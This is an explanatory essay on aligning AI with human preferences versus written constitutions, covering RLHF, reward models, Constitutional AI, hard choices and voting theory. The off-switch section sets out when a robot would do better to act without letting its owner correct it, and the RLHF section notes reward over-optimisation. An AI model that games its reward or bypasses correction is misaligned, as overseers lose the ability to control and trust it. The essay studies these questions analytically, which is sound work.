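# Aligning AI with preferences or stated values, and the limits for moral reflection and disagreement

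## What does it mean to align an AI with preferences or with stated values?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defines AI alignment, roughly, as the technical project of getting an AI system to act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. It also notes that "human values" is a notoriously imprecise phrase. Training an AI system requires something more definite. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word of text from the internet. A model that predicts text well will not necessarily follow instructions helpfully or safely, so developers train it further on some record of what people care about.

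Most of these records take one of two forms. In the preference-based approach, the record is a set of comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, and the developer reduces their choices to a ranking or a numerical reward. In the text-based approach, the record is a written statement of values or principles, which the developer relies on the model to interpret. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that both forms leave out what people need when they reconsider their values or disagree about them.

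### Preference, value, norm, principle

Suppose a friend in Mara's writing group shows her the first chapter of his novel, and it is dull. She drafts a flattering reply and a frank one, and sends the frank one.

Her *preference* is her ranking of the frank reply above the flattering one. The ranking doesn't include her reason, and she might have sent the same message out of rivalry or because it was shorter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even the ranking alone can mean a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour.

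Mara's *value* is honesty. She uses it to judge possible replies, and she cares about it for its own sake, not only for what it gets her. The group also has a *norm*: members expect every reader to name at least one weakness, and they complain about anyone who only praises. A member who doesn't care about honesty can still follow the norm, and Mara would still value honesty if she moved to a group that expected only encouragement. A *principle* is a general statement about how to act, meant to cover many cases. Hers might be "tell people the truth about their work while they can still change it", which also applies to a colleague's slides.

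### Training on comparisons

The standard preference-based method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and marked which behaviour they preferred. They could also mark the two as equally good or as impossible to compare. The researchers left the pairs that people could not compare out of the data.

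*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. They first wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The labelers then compared answers written by the model. In the simplest case, the model produces two answers to a prompt and a labeler picks one. To save time, OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

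The next step turns those choices into numbers. A *reward model*, itself a neural network, gives each answer a single score r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952, links the scores to the choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Chess uses Elo ratings similarly, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

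Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give high probability to the choices people actually made. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler picked A, a model that scores A higher by 1 gets a penalty of about 0.31, while one that scores A lower by 1 gets a penalty of about 1.31 and a stronger correction. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether the other 27 had a moral objection or were not paying attention. The formula assumes that every choice reflects a hidden score and that people usually pick the higher-scoring option, with some noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this assumption to rational choice theory in economics, which models people as maximising a single quantity.

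In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. No human judges these answers. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, because a model trained too hard to raise its score ends up producing answers that the reward model mistakenly rates highly.

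The results explain why the method spread. At the largest size, labelers preferred the trained model's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues explicitly say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

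A later variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by making the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups it with RLHF as "preference fine-tuning". The important similarity here is that both methods learn from records of which answers were chosen and which were rejected.

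### Training on a written constitution

In AI alignment, a *constitution* is a document of principles that a developer writes to train or guide a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, devised the training method described in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm and started from a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful. They gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, the model recommended an app. The researchers then instructed the model to critique whatever was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and is possibly illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking. They repeated the critique and rewrite several times per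 prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a model on the revised answers.

The second stage also uses comparisons. The newly trained model produces two answers to a prompt, and a separate model receives both along with one of the principles, such as a request to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probability the separate model assigns to each answer becomes the training label. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these machine-made comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one preference model on them all, and then ran ordinary RLHF. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) presents the method as a generalisation of RLHF in which a model with a list of principles does the labeling. Aligning an AI with preferences and aligning it with stated values are therefore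 often two parts of one procedure.

Bai and colleagues gave a good reason for putting the principles in writing. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody can read them all and summarise what they add up to, whereas anyone can read 16 principles. They also argued that a developer cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if these stay hidden. They conceded that they had picked their own in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. In a side experiment, they skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision. Large models produced answers that scored about as well for harmlessness, so a model can write out reasons that do little to improve its answer. The critiques were also often inaccurate or overstated.

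Constitutions have since grown considerably. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training and has Claude generate training data from it, including rankings of possible responses.

### The criticism, and three tests

In a passage of *Full-Stack Alignment* on how to represent values, Edelman and colleagues argue that neither aligning AI with preferences nor aligning it with stated values specifies what would make a new value or norm better than the one people hold now. As a result, they argue, both approaches struggle to support people, alone or in groups, who are reflecting on which values to uphold. The approaches also struggle to help reconcile conflicting values or norms, and to support repeated rounds of reasoning about the principles people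 live by together. They offer few resources against values getting worse, because spotting a decline also takes some idea of what better would be.

Edelman and colleagues judge whether a change in a value or norm is an improvement from the standpoint of the person who holds the value, or of the moral community that shares the norm, rather than by an outside standard. One value might improve on another by repairing an error or omission in it. When honesty and tact conflict, a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the person one is talking to, might explain when each should give way. Mara could come to think that her frank reply was accurate but still wrong, because it took no account of how a beginner hears criticism, and that what she had cared about all along was treating her friend as a serious writer. Her preference between the two replies might then reverse, but a log of her choices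 would record only the reversal, not what she had learned.

The criticism yields three tests to put to any approach:

1. Can it record why a person holds a value?
2. Does it specify what would count as an improvement on that value?
3. Does it give people who disagree a way to reach a shared rule?

Only the second restates the central claim directly. The first comes from an objection elsewhere in the same paper, that a preference ordering cannot express the idea that honesty matters *because* it enables trust. The third describes what reconciliation would have to achieve to be useful to a group.

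The reward model has trouble with the first test, as the formula above shows. When OpenAI's labelers evaluated finished models, they recorded more than a ranking. For example, they marked whether an answer gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. But the equation for fitting the reward model has no term for any of this. Written text is a less clear case, because a constitution can give reasons but doesn't have to. Anthropic has reported that teaching Claude the principles behind good behaviour can work better than training on examples of good behaviour alone, and that doing both appears to work best. This is a developer's account of its own model, and it concerns how reliably the model behaves, not whether the text helps anyone revise a value. Still, it is evidence against any claim that text-based training must leave out the reasons.

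A defender of RLHF could reasonably object that these tests set the wrong requirement. People can do the reflecting and arguing themselves, in families and parliaments, and training only has to pass on the result. OpenAI's InstructGPT models were much better assistants than GPT-3 without helping anyone settle a moral dispute. Edelman and colleagues reply, in effect, that this division of labour is too slow, because regulation and democratic feedback take years or decades while the technology keeps changing. How much the tests matter depends on how much of this reflecting and arguing people hand over to AI systems. They hardly matter for a tool that summarises documents, but they matter far more for an assistant that advises millions of people on contested questions, or for agents that negotiate on behalf of people with opposed values.

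The same tests apply to the critics' own proposal, a structured value model that limits what counts as a value and records how values relate. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that it is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### How common the preference-based approach is

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four heavily cited papers and collected 576 others, from 2016 to 2024, that cite them. They discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two annotators read each one and answered a list of questions about it.

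Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 9% based values on principles. The annotators judged that 53% treated values as static, either explicitly or by never explaining how values might change.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper works with preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defines value. The 53% figure bears most directly on reflection, but it should carry almost no weight because annotators agreed on static versus dynamic only 51.0% of the time, which is close to what guessing would produce. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70%.

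The choice of starting papers matters more. The four are the 2017 paper with the film clips, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, and two early Anthropic papers on assistants. All of them concern general-purpose assistants or training from human feedback. Papers that cite them will be full of preference data, so the 82% describes the research that grew out of RLHF much better than it describes alignment research as a whole. The survey is also not an independent check on the critics, because Smart and colleagues name the 2024 critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues as one of their starting points.

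Papers on constitutional training are also hard to classify as treating values either as preferences or as principles, because the method uses written principles to produce preferences. The survey's corpus ends in 2024, before Anthropic published its current constitution, so it cannot show how far practice has since moved towards written documents.

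## What does a record of preferences leave out?

Training on comparisons treats a person's rankings as a stand-in for their values. Critics see problems with this even for a single person, before anyone combines different people's rankings. They object that a ranking mixes values with other influences, leaves out the person's reasons and puts everything on one scale. They add that somebody has to choose which comparisons to ask about.

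### What a choice reveals

In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) described how economists infer preferences from behaviour. A person who chooses x when y was available has "revealed" a preference for x over y, and their utility is a set of numbers that are higher for preferred options. Under these definitions, anyone who chooses consistently is maximising their own utility, even "a raving altruist". The theory explains behaviour by preferences that are themselves defined by behaviour. Sen allowed that it has some content, because people can break the consistency requirement by choosing x one day and y the next. But the economist then can't easily tell whether the person was inconsistent or had changed their tastes.

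Sen argues that revealed preference presumes "too little and too much". It presumes too little because it ignores evidence about a person's preferences and welfare other than their choices. It presumes too much because it treats a choice as a measure of welfare, when the choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. The fool in the title "Rational Fools" is a person whose single preference ordering has to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual behaviour, and who sees no need to distinguish between them.

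Edelman and colleagues apply this to AI. Revealed preferences include impulse purchases, fads and addictions as well as values. If someone puts career ahead of relationships, the ranking is the same whether they do it out of ambition or because of pressure from other people. A recommender system that learns from clicks will treat compulsive scrolling as a wish to scroll.

The objection is weaker against RLHF than against recommender systems. Addiction is not the main worry with RLHF, because OpenAI's labelers were making deliberate judgements about other people's prompts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe these as judgements of how good something is of its kind, such as how well an answer follows instructions. Such judgements can still combine several values into one verdict.

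Economists also reply that the data can be cleaned. Some exclude choices that people make under distorting conditions such as addiction. Others correct for known biases, or ask people which of their own preferences they would rather have. Edelman and colleagues answer that each repair depends on a judgement from outside the preference framework, because somebody has to decide which conditions distort a choice. They're right that preference data alone can't establish what people value, but a researcher with a sensible view of addiction might still make good use of the data.

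### The dispute over free speech

The objection about reasons applies even if the data are perfectly clean. Edelman and colleagues illustrate it with a dispute over harmful speech. One person argues that free speech matters because it enables truth-seeking and democratic deliberation. Another argues for limits on harmful speech because human dignity and safety take precedence. They could examine each other's reasons by asking whether unmoderated debate helps people find the truth, or whether harassment drives some people out of democratic deliberation. A preference dataset would record only that one person ranks free speech above content moderation and the other ranks them the opposite way, much as it would record a disagreement about ice cream.

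The argument is that a ranking leaves out the reasons people often have for it. Those reasons bear on how the ranking should extend to new cases and what evidence should change it, so the ranking alone can't settle either question.

Two people can have the same preferences for different reasons, and a record of those preferences wouldn't predict that they'd respond differently to new evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank free speech above moderation. Ana thinks open debate helps people find the truth, while Ben doesn't trust any company to decide what others may read. They then see good evidence that automated accounts are burying accurate posts. Ana now has a reason to accept removing those accounts. Ben doesn't, though he might accept it if a jury of users made the decisions.

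Edelman and colleagues make the same point about moral progress. When a society moves from accepting slavery to rejecting it, a model built on preferences records a change from one preference ordering to another. It cannot represent the general principle of human dignity that made the change an improvement.

### Can a utility function contain the reasons?

A defender of utility functions can reply that the example describes the options too crudely. Ana could rank whole histories, including what people knew, who decided and by what procedure, instead of ranking "free speech" against "moderation". She would then rank removal above non-removal in histories where automated accounts bury accurate posts, and Ben would rank non-removal higher unless a jury decided. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* (2019) is probably the best-known defence of building AI around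 human preferences, uses "preferences" broadly to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. In this sense, a person can prefer that people keep promises and follow fair procedures, just as they can prefer one meal to another.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant a good deal of this. Their sharper criticism is of the reward functions common in reinforcement learning, which add up a reward for each step:

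U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s is the state of the world at each step and a is the action taken. Such a function can't reward keeping a promise unless the description of the current state includes the promise. A utility function over the whole sequence can, but it is much harder to learn. Suppose a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. They may like apples more, but a function that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence and zero to every other fits the behaviour just as well. Unless we restrict the form of the utility function, we can't rule it out from the data.

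Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They show that, assuming only that more of any objective is never worse, finding the exact best outcome for two people can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Utility functions with a simple structure avoid this worst case, but the defender's reply depended on giving up simple structure so that the function could represent more.

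If we had Ana's complete utility function and didn't need to learn it, we would know her ranking under every possible body of evidence, so we could distinguish her from Ben. The reply is right to that extent, and the critics overstate their case if they say that preferences cannot reflect reasons at all.

Making the function complete doesn't answer the objection about reasoning. Suppose a sound argument and a clever advertising campaign would each turn Ana against free speech. Her complete function would include both reversals, but nothing in it would mark one as learning and the other as manipulation. The defender could add Ana's ranking of the ways her mind might change, and she would presumably put argument above advertising. She would have a reason for that, perhaps that arguments give her something to check, and the new ranking would omit that reason too. An answer key with no working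 has the same defect, because a student who doubts a correct answer can't use the key to find out why it's correct.

Perhaps people could reason first and store the result as a ranking, so that the utility function doesn't have to do the reasoning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions that fits this quite well. A person first *evaluates* the options by each value separately. They then *commensurate*, which means weighing those evaluations against each other in context. They sometimes have a justification for the weighing, and sometimes leave a pair of options unranked. Finally, they *decide*. A preference appears only at the end of the second stage, so to revise it for a reason, a person has to go back to the evaluating and weighing. An AI meant to help them needs some access to those stages too.

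A simpler approach would treat values as numerical inputs to a score, such as a weight times honesty plus a weight times helpfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this leaves out most of the work of judging an action. The weight only sets how much helpfulness counts. To judge whether an action was helpful, someone still has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it.

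### Hard choices

So far, every option has had a place in the ranking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) starts with two options that seem impossible to rank against each other. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. Even with good estimates of what each choice would achieve, he found neither better than the other.

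They might be exactly equal. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to check:

1. The student prefers neither joining (A) nor staying (B).
2. A slightly better version of joining (A+), in which he contributes a little more to the fight, is better than A.
3. If A and B were equal, A+ would have to be better than B.
4. The student still doesn't prefer A+ to B.

A and B are therefore not equal, although neither is better. Wang calls such options *incommensurable*. No assignment of single scores fits the student's attitudes. For example, if A and B both score 10 and A+ scores 10.1, then A+ beats B, but the student does not prefer A+ to B.

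The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that such options can be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equal. Wang agrees with her that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and can go from having no preference to having one without learning any new facts. If so, reflection sometimes creates a preference that an earlier survey could not have found.

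Wang concludes that preference data can record the same choice for different reasons. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may simply prefer Lisbon, may have found the two incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard at first and then deliberated their way to a preference. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases, and an AI trained on it will treat it as a preference. Similarly, if the person picks each city half the time, a reward model gives the two cities equal scores whether the person was indifferent or torn.

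Wang concludes that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly separate incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This seems right about a single choice but too strong about a pattern of choices. A researcher could run the small-improvement test on behaviour by making Lisbon a little cheaper and asking again. A person who was exactly indifferent should now reliably choose Lisbon, while a person who was torn may still choose each city about half the time. Someone who was merely unsure what they would enjoy might do the same, so uncertainty is still hard to rule out. Still, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by economists that found people do have incomplete preferences, so they evidently think a well-designed experiment can detect them. The usual dataset of pairwise choices isn't designed to detect them.

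A formal model of preferences doesn't have to put everything on one scale, as defenders of such models rightly reply to critics. It can give each option a range of utilities, or a separate score for each value, and leave some pairs unranked. Wang sketches a version with several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. A model that puts 55% of the weight on cost ranks Lisbon higher, by 6.65 to 6.35, and one that puts 45% on cost ranks Barcelona higher by the same margin. Because the rankings differ, the system reports a hard choice. It still does so if Lisbon's cost score rises to 8.2, but at 9 both models rank Lisbon first. Wang offers this as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it.

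Some decision theorists think incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. Sartre's student could trade A+ for B, since he doesn't prefer A+ to B, and then trade B for A, ending up with something worse than he started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under that rule, the student would refuse to trade B for A.

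The formal reply therefore refutes the claim about a single scale. A model with gaps can identify a hard choice, but the gap doesn't help the student think it through. Wang argues that current AI agents couldn't resolve such a choice by deliberation, and that letting them revise their own objectives to do so would create risks that are hard to assess.

### Russell's case for uncertainty

A minority of philosophers think that hard choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better. On that view, an AI needs a good account of uncertainty. Russell's defence of aligning AI with preferences centres on such an account. He doesn't think anyone can write down a complete record of human preferences. He wants machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, and that treat human behaviour as evidence about them.

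Russell and his colleagues use a small model to show how this could keep a machine open to correction. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is +2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and lets the owner decide, and the owner reliably approves good plans and stops bad ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off. This incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain of its estimate, and it weakens as the owner makes more mistakes. With these numbers, a robot whose owner gave the wrong verdict more than 40% of the time would do better to go ahead without waiting.

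This defence is stronger than the claim that preferences can encode everything, because it only requires the machine to treat its record as incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such uncertainty may avoid some dangerous incentives, which is an advantage over a system that treats its reward model as final.

But the correction is to the machine's estimate of the owner's preferences. The basic model assumes that those preferences already exist and that the owner's behaviour gradually reveals them. In some versions, the owner is discovering them too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's values can also drift, or change because someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, and that later preferences aren't always better informed than earlier ones. In such cases, there is no fixed set of preferences that the machine can learn by waiting for more evidence. Proposals to satisfy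 what a person would want under better conditions try to provide a fixed set, but they have to say which conditions are better.

Uncertainty also helps only if the robot considers the right possibilities. If Ana cares about truth-seeking and every utility function the robot considers is about safety or company profits, it will go on asking her questions and still miss what she cares about.

### Choosing the comparisons

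Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about the questions used to elicit preferences. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, and nobody can answer more than a tiny fraction of them. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about particular trade-offs, such as telling the truth when a kind lie is available or keeping a promise under pressure. But a researcher who knows to ask these questions already understands what integrity is. Edelman and colleagues conclude that eliciting preferences requires a theory of value, and that researchers who do it well use one without admitting it.

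The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion applies to every method. An interviewer who asks people to describe their values also has to choose the questions, and someone writing a constitution has to choose what to include. The argument undermines the idea that preference data are neutral and gives researchers a reason to state their assumptions openly, but not to stop asking for comparisons.

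Software can help choose which questions to ask. Zilberstein and colleagues built an algorithm that picks each question based on the person's earlier answers, and used it to study how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Earlier studies of organ allocation often had people choose between two patients. Zilberstein and colleagues had them choose between two sets of results for the whole system, because they wanted people to state the goal and leave the method to the computer. In one comparison, the second option added 0.7 years of life per donor and prevented 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but patients from disadvantaged communities received 55 fewer transplants a year.

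The algorithm assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of six outcomes:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

When a person chooses x over y, the algorithm discards any weights that would have given y the higher total, with some allowance for error. It then searches for a question that will shrink the remaining set. The 26 participants, all from academic communities, needed between 17 and 74 comparisons, with an average of 39.8. The researchers averaged the participants' weights, which is a contestable way to combine people's preferences, and trained an allocation policy to score well on the averaged weights. They tested the policy in a simulation based on real events from April to December 2019.

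| Outcome | Average weight | Current US policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
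| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The optimised policy achieved 95% of the utility that a planner with perfect knowledge of the future could have achieved, against 66% for the current policy. The researchers took the weights from the participants' comparisons alone, not from anything participants wrote about their choices. Scoring both policies by these weights somewhat favours the optimised policy, because the current one was never designed to satisfy them. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted life years to gain reached 92% without using anyone's elicited preferences. The 40 comparisons per person therefore account for only a small part of the improvement over current policy, although they did shift the results towards disadvantaged patients, as participants wanted.

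Zilberstein and colleagues also tested how accurately the weights described each person by asking ten further questions. The learned formula matched 75.8% of the answers exactly. Thirteen participants had taken the option of explaining their choices in writing. The researchers gave language models these participants' answers and explanations and had them predict the ten further choices. The formula was right 82.3% of the time and the best language-model method 79.2%, even though that method also had the formula's weights. On 130 predictions, the difference is four answers. This is good evidence that written reasons needn't improve predictions in a task like this one, but weak evidence that the formula is better.

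The test measured how well explanations predict a person's next answer. A person who is reconsidering their values may well give a different answer next time, so the result isn't evidence that the reasons were useless for reflection. The algorithm assumes that each participant has one fixed set of weights. If someone decided after 20 questions that they had been undervaluing patients who are hard to match, the algorithm would have to treat the difference between their early and late answers as error.

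Before anyone answered a question, the researchers had also chosen, with advice from clinicians, which six outcomes would count. A participant who thought waiting time should matter for its own sake could say so in the comment box, but no answers to the questions could add a seventh outcome to the formula. Edelman and colleagues say every elicitation needs a theory of value, and this study's list of six outcomes reflects one.

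Participants could also mark a pair as "too close to call", but did so in only 12 of the 260 answers to the ten-question checks. This fits a concession by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a single score is adequate in narrow contexts where people are willing to trade off their values, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Strikingly, participants were willing to make such trade-offs with lives at stake. But the algorithm treats "too close to call" as a near tie, so it would record a participant who was torn like Sartre's student as almost indifferent. Wang uses organ allocation as a central example of a hard choice, and describes a liver-transplant study in which the researchers mapped the best available trade-offs and left policymakers to argue about which to adopt.

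## What happens to moral disagreement when preferences are combined?

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons gives each answer a single score, however much those people disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the standard method treats conflicting choices as noisy evidence of one shared judgement. This is sensible when raters are all estimating the same thing, such as whether a summary leaves out an important fact, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But when raters disagree because they hold different values, there is no shared judgement to recover. Training then works as a voting rule, turning conflicting rankings into one ranking for everybody. An and Du point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to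 combine preferences.

### Which voting rule a reward model follows

In the Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Ranking candidates by total points gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate, which is how often voters place a candidate above a randomly chosen rival.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that training with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers in the same order. For any two answers a and b:

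r(a) > r(b) if and only if Borda(a) > Borda(b)

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. If some rival answers appear more often than others, they count for more in the average.

The proof looks at where training stops. At the best fit, no small change to a score can lower the total penalty. For each answer, this happens when the wins that the model predicts equal the wins that people actually gave it:

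Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a beats c), summing over all rivals c

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap in model scores into a probability. The right-hand side is a's Borda score times the number of rivals, and the left-hand side rises with a's model score. If b had the higher Borda score but a's model score were at least as high as b's, the model would predict at least as many wins for a as for b, which contradicts the equation. Developers often add a small penalty on large model scores, but this doesn't change the order. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

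### A worked example

Suppose a parent who is worried about her teenage daughter asks a chatbot whether to read the girl's messages. The chatbot has three possible answers:

- A: don't read them.
- B: read them, but tell her first.
- C: read them secretly.

Sixty percent of the raters care most about privacy and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% care most about safety and rank them B, C, A.

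| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.31 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.55 |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to B and A to C. (The table sets B's reward at 0.) With these rewards, the model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C. The actual figure is 60% in both cases, which matches only the average of the two predictions.

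If we remove C, A wins 60–40, though no rater has changed their mind about A or B. A needs the support of more than two-thirds of raters to win when C is on the list, but just over half when it isn't. In ordinary RLHF, C would be on the list only because the language model happened to write it.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the reward model, a step that looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues show that this switches the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the same raters now produce a chatbot that tells the parent not to read the messages.

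Reinforcement learning then magnifies any gap in the reward model's scores. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of giving B over A by exp(β × 0.31), where β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained one would choose B over A 58% of the time at β = 1 and 96% at β = 10, when users would see little sign that most raters disagreed.

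B may still be good advice. It is nobody's last choice, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers with a narrower majority behind them. A parent might reasonably want the answer that the fewest people would find outrageous, though critics of Borda complain that it rewards blandness.

The calculation doesn't depend on why B is acceptable. Suppose the privacy group knows of good evidence that secret monitoring makes teenagers hide more from their parents, and the safety group doesn't. Or suppose the parent mentioned that an adult stranger has been writing to her daughter, and the privacy group missed that line. The win rates are the same in both cases, so the rewards are the same. A better argument can affect the result only if it changes what raters choose, and the procedure doesn't pass one group's arguments to the other.

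### Strength of feeling

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information annoys 80% of users by 1 unit and benefits the other 20% by 10 units. The average effect of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

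They prove that no method can always recover these averages from comparisons alone. Halpern and colleagues add that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing convictions. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough.

Counting how strongly people hold their preferences would help the low-income students, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a moral disagreement, because people can be strongly convinced by a bad argument. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

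### Arrow's theorem and the choice of rule

If Borda gives odd results, we could use a better rule, but no rule is perfect. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, explains why. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z. The voters rank the options as follows: four choose X, Y, Z; four choose X, Z, Y; nine choose Y, Z, X; four choose Z, X, Y; and two choose Z, Y, X.

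| Rule | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Z gets 25 points, Y gets 24 and X gets 20 | Z, Y, X |
| Instant runoff | Z has the fewest first places and drops out, then X beats Y 12–11 | X, Y, Z |
| Ranked pairs | X beats Y 12–11, Y beats Z 13–10 and Z beats X 15–8; the rule ignores the narrowest win | Y, Z, X |

Each rule produces a different winner. The group can't follow the majority on every pair either, because majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This can happen even when every voter's preferences are consistent.

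In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. Suppose there are at least three options and we want a rule that meets four requirements:

1. It works whatever rankings people hold.
2. It always produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

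Arrow showed that the only rule that meets all four requirements is a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always decide the group's. Borda breaks the fourth requirement, which is why the option of reading secretly could determine whether not reading or reading openly ranked higher. Conitzer and colleagues respond to the theorem in the usual way, by relaxing that requirement and choosing among the many rules that remain. A developer can still use voting, but has to choose which reasonable requirement to give up.

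### The axioms that reward learning breaks

Social choice theorists call such requirements axioms and use them to compare rules. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two of them. *Pareto optimality* is Arrow's third requirement, that a unanimous preference must carry over to the result. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority's choices on each pair fit together into one ranking that the model can represent, the result is that ranking.

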